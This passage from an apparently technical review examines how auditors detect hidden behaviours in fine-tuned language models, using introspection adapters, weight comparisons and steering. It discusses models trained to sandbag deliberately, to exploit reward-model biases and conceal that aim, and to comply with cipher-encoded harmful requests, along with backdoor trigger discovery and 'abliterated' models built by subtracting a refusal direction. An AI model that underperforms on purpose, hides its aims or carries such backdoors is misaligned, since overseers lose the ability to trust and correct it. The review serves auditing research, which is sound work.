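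Larger models benefited more from the adapter. Using five of the categories and only the first stage of training, Shenoy and colleagues raised the rate of correct reports to 37.7% in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% in one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

Training on more categories of behaviour also helped, but mainly with new behaviours from those same categories. As the number of categories rose from one to seven, the 14-billion-parameter model's rate on these behaviours rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. Its rate on AuditBench rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

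### Results on unfamiliar models

AuditBench's investigator succeeded in 59% of audits when Shenoy and colleagues gave it an introspection adapter. The next-best method in their comparison reached 53%, and the best method that reads a model's internal states reached 44%. The adapter's lead may be smaller than this suggests, because Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58% for AuditBench's own best tool. Shenoy and colleagues also chose an adapter trained on six of the eight categories because it performed best overall. If they judged that partly on AuditBench, the 59% may be slightly too high.

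They also tested nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. Another language model condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses, and at least one guess was right 57.8% of the time. The reports mentioned answering harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. Similarly, Goel and colleagues' adapters could report a behaviour but not its trigger.

A harder test used a Llama model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models and to conceal this. Across 100 questions, the model named 16 of these habits with the introspection adapter and 2 without it. It never stated the underlying aim of getting high scores from reward models, so an auditor could fix all 16 habits and leave that aim in place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions of activations to audit a similarly trained Claude model and did uncover its aim, but the two audits used different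 base models and investigators.

The sandbagging results are harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute had built two models that deliberately underperform, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter produced claims of some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers about these models and 15.8% of answers about AuditBench models that don't sandbag. If one model in twenty sandbags, a single claim raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 5% to only about 10%. Many answers about the same model could give a clearer signal if the false-positive rate were stable across models, but Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tuned Llama models to check this.

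The details of the reports were also wrong. A typical one described a model that would answer questions about current events incorrectly unless given a password, which closely follows the format of the adapter's training examples. Shenoy and colleagues don't conclude that the adapter detected sandbagging, because the two sandbagging models may resemble those examples in some other way, such as how they were trained.

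They also tested whether an adapter could report a behaviour already present in the base model. They planted one of two AuditBench behaviours in the base model, then trained a new adapter on further fine-tuned versions of that model without teaching it to report the planted behaviour. The adapter reported the two behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers when applied to the model itself. When they instead added the behaviours after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%. Without an adapter, the models never reported either behaviour under direct questioning.

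This gives introspection adapters one possible advantage over the comparison methods, which show no difference when a controller leaves a fault in the base model unchanged. But the advantage is weak, because the test covered only two behaviours and about nine in ten answers did not mention them.

### The auditing tool as a composite

An introspection adapter is itself a trained component that changes another model's internal processing. If the altered model has its own adapter, a linear step in the combined system computes

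Wh + ΔW h + BA h

W comes from the base model, ΔW from the adapter under audit, and BA from the introspection adapter. BA h changes the input to later layers, so the adapter under audit also receives different inputs than it would in normal use. The auditor is therefore questioning a different system from the one users will run.

Very small versions of the tool also work. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a steering vector at one layer made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent. A rank-1 adapter at one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the models already contain most of the information and that the adapter helps them report it. This matches earlier evidence that small controllers mostly bring out what a base model can already do.

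A steering vector made for another purpose may work as well as a trained adapter. In small experiments on the released Llama adapter, *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* (2026) found that a vector for playing a spy matched the adapter's detection rate, although it came from prompts unrelated to introspection. The adapter also seemed to suppress the behaviour that it led the model to report. If this holds more generally, an auditor who looks for the behaviour while the adapter is attached could wrongly conclude that the report was false.

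The same experiments showed that the reports are easy to influence. When the researchers started the model's answer with misleading words, correct reports became rare. Even a neutral opening was enough to make the base model produce a false claim, with or without the adapter. The adapter therefore didn't cause the problem, but it didn't prevent it either.

Introspection adapters can miss a controller that edits only activations. An auditor could attach an adapter to the composite while the controller runs, because the adapter doesn't need a weight difference as input. But a controller that acts only on questions about one medicine does nothing when the auditor asks about unusual habits, so the composite answers exactly as the base model would with the same adapter. A LoRA controller is easier to question because its weight change stays in place for every input. This may be why Goel and colleagues'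 adapters could find hidden topics without the trigger.

*WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) notes that adapters trained on models fine-tuned on examples may also perform poorly on models changed by reinforcement learning. This is a particular concern for controllers trained on a reward.

### Invented reports

Shenoy and colleagues warn that their adapters often invent behaviours, especially on the original base model, where many reports repeat behaviours from the training set. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) measured the problem on eight fine-tuned Qwen models, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. They asked each model each of 100 questions five times and counted a question as successful if any of the five answers described the expected behaviour.

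The introspection adapter's scores ranged from 0% to 100%. It scored 100% on a model that inserts French phrases into English answers, but 0% on one that switches entirely to French. It also scored 100% on a model that formats answers as a computer terminal session, but nearly zero on one that phrases everything as a request for cooperation. In the two failures, at least 99% of the answers confidently described some other behaviour. The two perfect scores may be partly due to earlier training on the same behaviours. The released training script suggests that the adapter was trained on both, but Kutsyk and Zieliński couldn't confirm this.

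When Kutsyk and Zieliński changed only the LoRA settings used to plant the French phrases, the adapter went from near-perfect reporting to almost none. So a developer who tests an introspection adapter on a few familiar models can't assume it will work on the next one.

Memorisation may explain some of this. Boëlle and colleagues trained an introspection adapter on 520 Qwen models and found that it memorised them within about 300 steps, after which its performance on AuditBench stopped improving. They then created extra training examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and combining the descriptions of their behaviours. This raised the rate of correct reports from about 15% to about 20%. On the models trained on documents and then with KTO to hide their behaviour, the rate rose by less than half a percentage point.

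Training also does little to teach the adapter to report that it found nothing. Every one of the 682 models has a planted behaviour, so "nothing unusual" is never the correct answer. In the DPO stage, the judge gives a bland answer such as "I try to be helpful" 3 or 4 points and an invented behaviour 1 or 2. But a preferred answer needs at least 7 points, so no pair favours a bland answer over an invented one. An obvious thing to try is adding harmless fine-tuned models, with "I found no unusual behaviour" as the correct answer.

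The adapter's training signal is also a proxy because it rewards agreement with the behaviour that researchers meant to plant, whether or not the model shows it. Some models in the rare-quirks category never showed their quirk in tests, but Shenoy and colleagues kept them because removing them made little difference to the results. An adapter can therefore be rewarded for reporting behaviour that a user would never see.

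The grading also allows vague answers. If a model writes very long responses, the judge is instructed to mark "I have issues with response length" as correct. Such an answer could help an auditor choose what to test, but it is not itself a finding.

Kutsyk and Zieliński's alternative, SAR, trains a new adapter for each model under audit. SAR uses the model's fine-tuning data to find a direction in its activations that represents what it learned, then trains the adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers questions about itself. Another part of the loss helps the model describe the behaviour in plain English instead of performing it. SAR succeeded on 66% of questions on average, against 39% for the introspection adapter, and invented behaviours in 29% of all answers instead of 59%. When Kutsyk and Zieliński re-estimated the reduction in invented behaviours using six independent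 raters, they got a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 instead of 2.

However, SAR needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. A 29% rate of invention is also still high, and SAR's training prompts may contribute to it because they include answers that already begin with a claim that there is something unusual to report.

### Reporting unplanned side effects

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters to report how models had actually changed, instead of what someone had meant to teach them. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many had been trained for purposes unrelated to safety. They gave each model and its base model harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and had a judge score how far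 each answer complied, from 1 to 5. The correct report for a category came from the difference:

change = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

A rise of 0.6 or more counted as "substantially riskier", while a change of less than 0.08 in either direction counted as "largely unchanged".

Their Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter also changes what the adapter receives. A standard introspection adapter reads the input to a layer, where it can't separate the base model's contribution from the change made by fine-tuning. The delta-aware version reads them separately:

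output = h_base + B [A₁ norm(h_base) ; A₂ norm(Δh)]

Here h_base is the output of the base weights, Δh is what the fine-tuning adapter would add, and norm rescales each to a standard size. A₁ and A₂ compress the two vectors, and the semicolon joins the results into one vector, which B turns into an edit. The method requires the base weights and the fine-tuning adapter to be separate, as they are in a composite before anyone merges the weights. It also replaces the original Δh with its own edit, so it moves even further from the system that users run.

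The table shows how well each method predicted the changes. Each figure averages accuracy and macro-F1 over two base models and two levels of detail. Macro-F1 gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. The probe reads the fine-tuned models' activations.

| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
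| Probe | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

The delta-aware version improved most when both the model and the category were new, which is the most realistic test, but its practical value was modest even there. For the Gemma models, it correctly reported whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.0% for always giving the most common label. For the Qwen models, the figures were 56.3% and 48.4%.

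Separating the two inputs seemed to matter. In the hardest test on the Qwen models, the macro-F1 score for the detailed labels was 32.5 with separate inputs. It fell to 17.5 when Yoshida and colleagues added the inputs together first, and was below 19 when they supplied only one.

Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that, given the probe's results, introspection has no clear practical advantage for predicting labels. The adapter's advantage is that it can describe a change in words, and the delta-aware version's reports scored higher than the standard adapter's in every test. The judge compared those reports with reports that a language model had written from the models' real answers.

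### Confirming a report by behaviour

Anyone acting on one of these reports should confirm it first. If a report says a composite adds errors when asked to fix spelling, the auditor should detach the introspection adapter, give the composite a few hundred spelling tasks, and repeat them with the controller switched off. A higher error rate with the controller on would confirm both the behaviour and its source. If the rates are equally high, the behaviour probably comes from the base model.

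Kutsyk and Zieliński ran a related check on the model that switches to French. They trained a separate SAR adapter at each of five points during that model's fine-tuning and measured how reliably the trigger produced French at each point. When the trigger still had little effect, at most 8% of questions led to a correct report. Once the model had largely learned the behaviour, more than half led to one. The reports therefore followed what the model had learned, even though every adapter was trained on the same kind of data. The check covered only one behaviour in one training run.

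Internal evidence might eventually help auditors decide which reports to test first. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make choices for fictional characters with particular preferences. After enough training, some could also describe those preferences accurately without being taught to. In these models, the components that mattered for making a choice overlapped more with those that mattered for describing it. An auditor could look for this overlap without knowing whether the description was true, but the evidence so far comes from a controlled setting with simple preferences.

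These tools are generally weaker when the party under audit controls the weights, since it can train the model to give misleading reports.

Failing to reproduce a reported behaviour doesn't show that the report was false, because the behaviour may depend on a trigger the auditor doesn't know. Goel and colleagues used three-digit codes as triggers, so an auditor who knew the format could try all 1,000. If the trigger could be any phrase, there are too many possibilities to test, and a correct report of a backdoor may remain unconfirmed.

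## Case reports from released models

Researchers also learn what edits do by examining released models that anyone can download. None of these cases was set up to answer a question about controllers, and few involve a controller that is still running when the model answers. The most complete record is of an edit that one language model made to another's weights in November 2026.

### How GPT-6 Astra stopped a small model from looping

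Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open model with a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. In this mode it often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens, a fault its developers warn about. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the model's mathematics without gradient descent. Astra could work on the weights in Python and run the model up to 50 times, on a batch of problems or texts each time.

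*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the steps from the published logs. Astra wrote four short pieces of useful reasoning and a looping version of each. It ran all eight texts through the model, averaged the activations for each kind, and took the difference between the two averages. The loop direction u is this difference scaled to length one.

Astra then edited the matrices that produce the MLPs' outputs in layers 15 and 19. In such a matrix, column wⱼ is the vector that neuron j adds to the residual stream when it is active. The edit subtracts a multiple of the part that points along u:

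wⱼ → wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

With α = 1, the neuron no longer writes anything along u, and with α = 6, a neuron that used to write 1 along u writes −5. Astra tried several versions on practice problems. With a random direction in place of u, the model solved only 12.5% of the problems, little more than it solved without any edit.

| Columns edited in each layer | α | Practice problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
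| None | – | about 9 |
| All | 1 | 33 |
| All | 2 | 43 |
| All | 3 | 48 |
| 64 | 6 | 55 |

The last version became the final edit. It changes the 64 columns in each layer that wrote most along u on looping text. Together, these columns make up 0.016% of the model's weights. Finding u took about 15 minutes, and choosing the columns and α took about eight hours.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33%.

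### Native weight editing or steering?

Takehi and colleagues call this native weight editing and predict that language models will soon optimise networks by reasoning about their weights. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Zhi Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue that Astra used ordinary activation steering with well-chosen synthetic data. They also point out that the prompt named looping as a possible problem but didn't explain how to fix it.

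The steering description follows from the formula. Let aⱼ be the activity of neuron j. The edited MLP's output is the original output plus

s·u, where s = −6 × Σ aⱼ(u·wⱼ)

and the sum covers the 64 edited neurons. The direction u is fixed, while the strength s depends on how active those neurons are at each token. If together they write 0.1 along u, the edit adds −0.6 and their total becomes −0.5. An ordinary steering vector would add the same amount everywhere. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed found that these neurons write 40–56% more along u on looping text than on finished reasoning, so the edit pushes harder where it is needed.

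Zhi Wang and colleagues improved the edit by training the component that sets its strength while keeping its direction fixed. They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a much better direction than the model's real answers. Barry's results show the same advantage, but by a smaller margin. Barry's version of the edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500 with Astra's direction and 47.8% with a direction taken from the model's real answers.

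Many weight changes have an equivalent activation edit, so the formula alone doesn't show whether Astra understood the weights. Astra's method is better evidence. Honnibal (2026) objects in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra never read Qwen's raw numbers, but wrote Python programs and ran the model, as a human engineer would. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that Sean Goedecke also concluded that Astra took the steps a human researcher would take.

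The steering account explains the Qwen edit better, but it doesn't explain Takehi and colleagues' other experiments. In some of those, Astra worked from raw numbers alone. For example, it named the game that a network of about 17,000 weights had learned to play.

The steering account is also more useful to an auditor, because it reduces 131,072 changed weights to one direction and one strength per token. But the released model has no separate controller to switch off. Anyone who downloads *Qwen3.5-0.8B-weight-space-programming* gets a complete model, and only a comparison with the original weights shows what changed. Syed compared them and found that only two matrices differed. In each, a single direction accounted for all but about 0.3% of the change.

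### Where the gain in mathematics came from

The edit mostly let the model finish answers it could already work out, as Takehi and colleagues say. When they tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, its score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

The original report compared the loop direction with a random one, but not with simpler ways of stopping loops. Maier (2026) raised this objection within days in *Weight-Space Programming*, and others soon supplied the comparisons.

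Barry chose the columns and strengths by solving a linear program, which finds the smallest change that pushes looping tokens away from u while hardly moving productive ones. The program takes about a minute to solve, and its solution changes an eighth as many weights. Syed used gradient descent to train 1,398 weights on the model's own correct answers.

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the task to Claude Opus 5.5, which changed the output step instead of a loop direction. It altered the scores for the word "Wait" and for the marker that ends the thinking. It also shrank the activation just before the output step, multiplying every token's score by a factor c below 1. Sampling at temperature T then works like sampling the original scores at temperature T/c. For example, T = 0.6 and c = 0.75 give an effective temperature of 0.8. The extra randomness helps the model break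 out of repetition.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| Unedited, thinking on | 7.9 |
| Astra's edit | 48.1 |
| Astra's edit, re-run by Barry | 50.9 |
| Linear program with Astra's direction (Barry) | 51.7 |
| Gradient descent on 1,398 weights (*A Bias in Disguise*) | 47.1 |
| Claude's edit (Kundu) | 58.1 |
| Claude's scaling step alone (Kundu) | 20.9–22.1 |
| Unedited, thinking off | 44–52 |

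The scores come from separate runs, so differences of a few points mean little. The last row, from Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), matters most for interpreting the sixfold gain. Thinking is off by default in this model, and in that mode the unedited model does about as well as the edited one does with thinking on. The gain is real, but it comes mostly from repairing a failing mode.

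The result also depends on how long the model may write. When Syed cut the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model solved 6.7% of the problems with Astra's edit and 39.5% with the gradient edit. With Astra's edit, the model still thinks at length, and its median answer used about 23,000 tokens.

### Repeat runs and a selected success

The case drew attention because the gain was so large. One post about it on X had nearly 10 million views. Successes are more likely to get this kind of attention, so less successful runs are harder to find.

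Takehi and colleagues' results were uneven. Maier notes that they report one run for each budget, and that the run with 25 uses of the model reached only 14.1% on MATH-500. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra make 16 attempts on two Qwen models. Three attempts to improve the small model's mathematics gained 29, 5 and 27 points. All three changed the same matrix in layer 23, which Astra's original edit had not changed. Astra kept the original weights in six of the 16 attempts.

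Gains during the search often failed to carry over to new problems. On a set of scientific programming tasks, the small model's best score rose from 11% to 50% during the search but stayed at zero on the held-out tasks. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters gained 30 points in mathematics during the search but lost 0.35 points on the held-out problems. It already solved 97.7% of those problems, so it had little room to improve.

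Choosing the best of many noisy scores could produce part of this gap. Suppose an editor tries 20 versions of an edit on 64 problems each, and every version has a true success rate of 50%. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 62% on average. An editor that searches this way has no trained reward, but it can still overfit to the score it uses. Testing the chosen edit on fresh problems removes this bias, as Takehi and colleagues did with MATH-500.

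### Tests other than competition mathematics

Takehi and colleagues also tested school mathematics, where the score rose from 13.8% to 67.1%, and IFEval, which measures instruction following, where it rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. Kundu got a similar improvement with Claude's edit and found that nearly all of it came from the scaling step, so a better IFEval score here doesn't necessarily mean that the model understands instructions better.

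Syed tested whether Astra's edit harms the model with thinking off, where loops are not the problem. The edit lowered the MATH-500 score from 41.0% to 37.2%, a drop close to what chance could produce, and raised scores in school mathematics and programming by about 2 points each. These tests show no clear harm in this mode, which is the model's default, but they can't rule out a small loss.

An edit may also work less well when the wording of the prompt changes. Skianis and Likas tested edits written by language models to teach short tasks. Under a question-and-answer wording that the editor hadn't seen, accuracy fell to 13%, compared with 89% when the unedited model had worked examples in its prompt. Astra's edit is probably less sensitive to wording, because it helped on three differently worded benchmarks.

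These tests all measure ability and would not show whether the edit made the model more willing to help with harmful requests or more inclined to flatter its users. Systematic tests of steering have found such side effects, so good scores in mathematics and programming are weak evidence that the edit did not cause them.

The record is otherwise unusually open. Maier reports that Takehi and colleagues published every prompt, reply and piece of code, and that a Hugging Face engineer rebuilt the edited model from the logs and retested it. Outsiders could therefore find the weaknesses in the first interpretation within two weeks.

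### Altered models on public hosts

Most altered models on public hosts come with much less documentation. Harabor and colleagues report that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, a label that means someone has removed the direction behind the model's refusals. A common way to do this is the subtraction Astra used, with α = 1 and a refusal direction in place of u. Individuals upload most of these models. Some have millions of downloads, and safety researchers use some of them.

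Harabor and colleagues tried to disable backdoors by steering because someone who removes a model's refusals before uploading it could also add a backdoor. In their tests, a direction derived from six questions that Anthropic researchers had used to detect backdoored models did no better than random directions. A direction that detects a backdoor may only reflect its presence, so steering along it won't necessarily affect the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

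Harabor and colleagues tested a realistic threat, but they chose models they knew had backdoors. So they didn't discover a backdoor in a popular download, and their results can't show how common backdoors are among the 9,000.

Other attempts to find unknown triggers have also fallen short. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed the auditor knew the harmful action and had to find its trigger, such as the year being 2028. They trained steering vectors to produce the action without the trigger, then compared the vectors with sparse autoencoder features to guess the trigger. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark from 2026, reports that some methods can flag a poisoned model but none reliably brings out the backdoor itself.

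Having the original weights would make the auditor's job easier. If an uploader only subtracted a refusal direction, every edited matrix should differ from the original only along that direction, much as Syed found for Astra's edit. Any other difference would deserve a closer look, though it could also come from an honest uploader fine-tuning the model to repair damage.

A general-purpose language model might help interpret such a difference. Takehi and colleagues found that Astra couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two Gemma models had learned to flatter users. In Kundu's replication, Claude chose correctly in all six attempts on similar pairs, but it had been told that one model in each pair flattered, which an auditor of a downloaded model wouldn't know. Claude was also asked a more open question, what each of three small text models had been trained on. It answered "English"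 all 15 times, though the models had been trained on Python code, romanised Japanese and English respectively.

### Adapters and the models they were made for

Developers also publish adapters separately from the base model. Raschka, in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, describes BTL-3, a rank-32 LoRA adapter for coding agents. Its developers made it specifically for Qwen3.6-27B, and Raschka notes its strong benchmark results. Those results apply to the adapter and base model together. A user can't infer from them how the adapter would behave on another base model, or whether it weakens Qwen3.6-27B's refusals.

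A LoRA adapter can run on a model it wasn't trained on, because its calculation, Wh + BAh, works for any matrix W of the right shape. An abliterated copy of Qwen3.6-27B normally keeps the original shapes, so BTL-3 should run on it without an error. The output could still be worse, or less safe, than the test results for either the adapter or the model suggest. The effects of such a transfer can be hard to predict, as with Sinii and colleagues' steering vectors, which helped some related Qwen models and harmed another.

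Combining two edits can also have unexpected effects. Syed added a gradient edit of 139,750 weights to Astra's edit and tested the pair on MATH-500, counting only answers the model finished.

| Edits applied | Solved (%) | Ran out of tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 52.1 | 32.0 |
| Gradient edit | 45.6 | 16.2 |
| Both at full strength | 49.7 | 0.5 |
| Astra's edit, gradient edit at half strength | 62.2 | 8.2 |

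At full strength, the combination did slightly worse than Astra's edit alone, though the difference could be chance. The gradient edit stopped the remaining loops, but it also cut short the long reasoning that Astra's edit depends on. At half strength, it left most of that reasoning in place. Syed chose the strength using the test problems themselves, so 62.2% is a slight overestimate.

This would have been hard to predict from the weights, since the two edits had only 58 changed weights in common. A host that checked each edit separately would have approved both without learning anything about their combined effect.

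A publisher could prevent accidental mismatches by releasing a digital fingerprint of the exact base weights with the adapter and having the software refuse any other base model. The fingerprint would confirm that a user has the pair the publisher tested, but not what the publisher tested for.

None of these cases involves a reward-trained controller that edits activations inside a product. Users would have trouble recognising such a case because they see only the finished text, and a fault caused by the controller would look like an ordinary mistake by the model. The company running the product could tell the two apart by repeating the request with the controller off, but only if it had kept the prompt, the controller's version and the strength of the edit.
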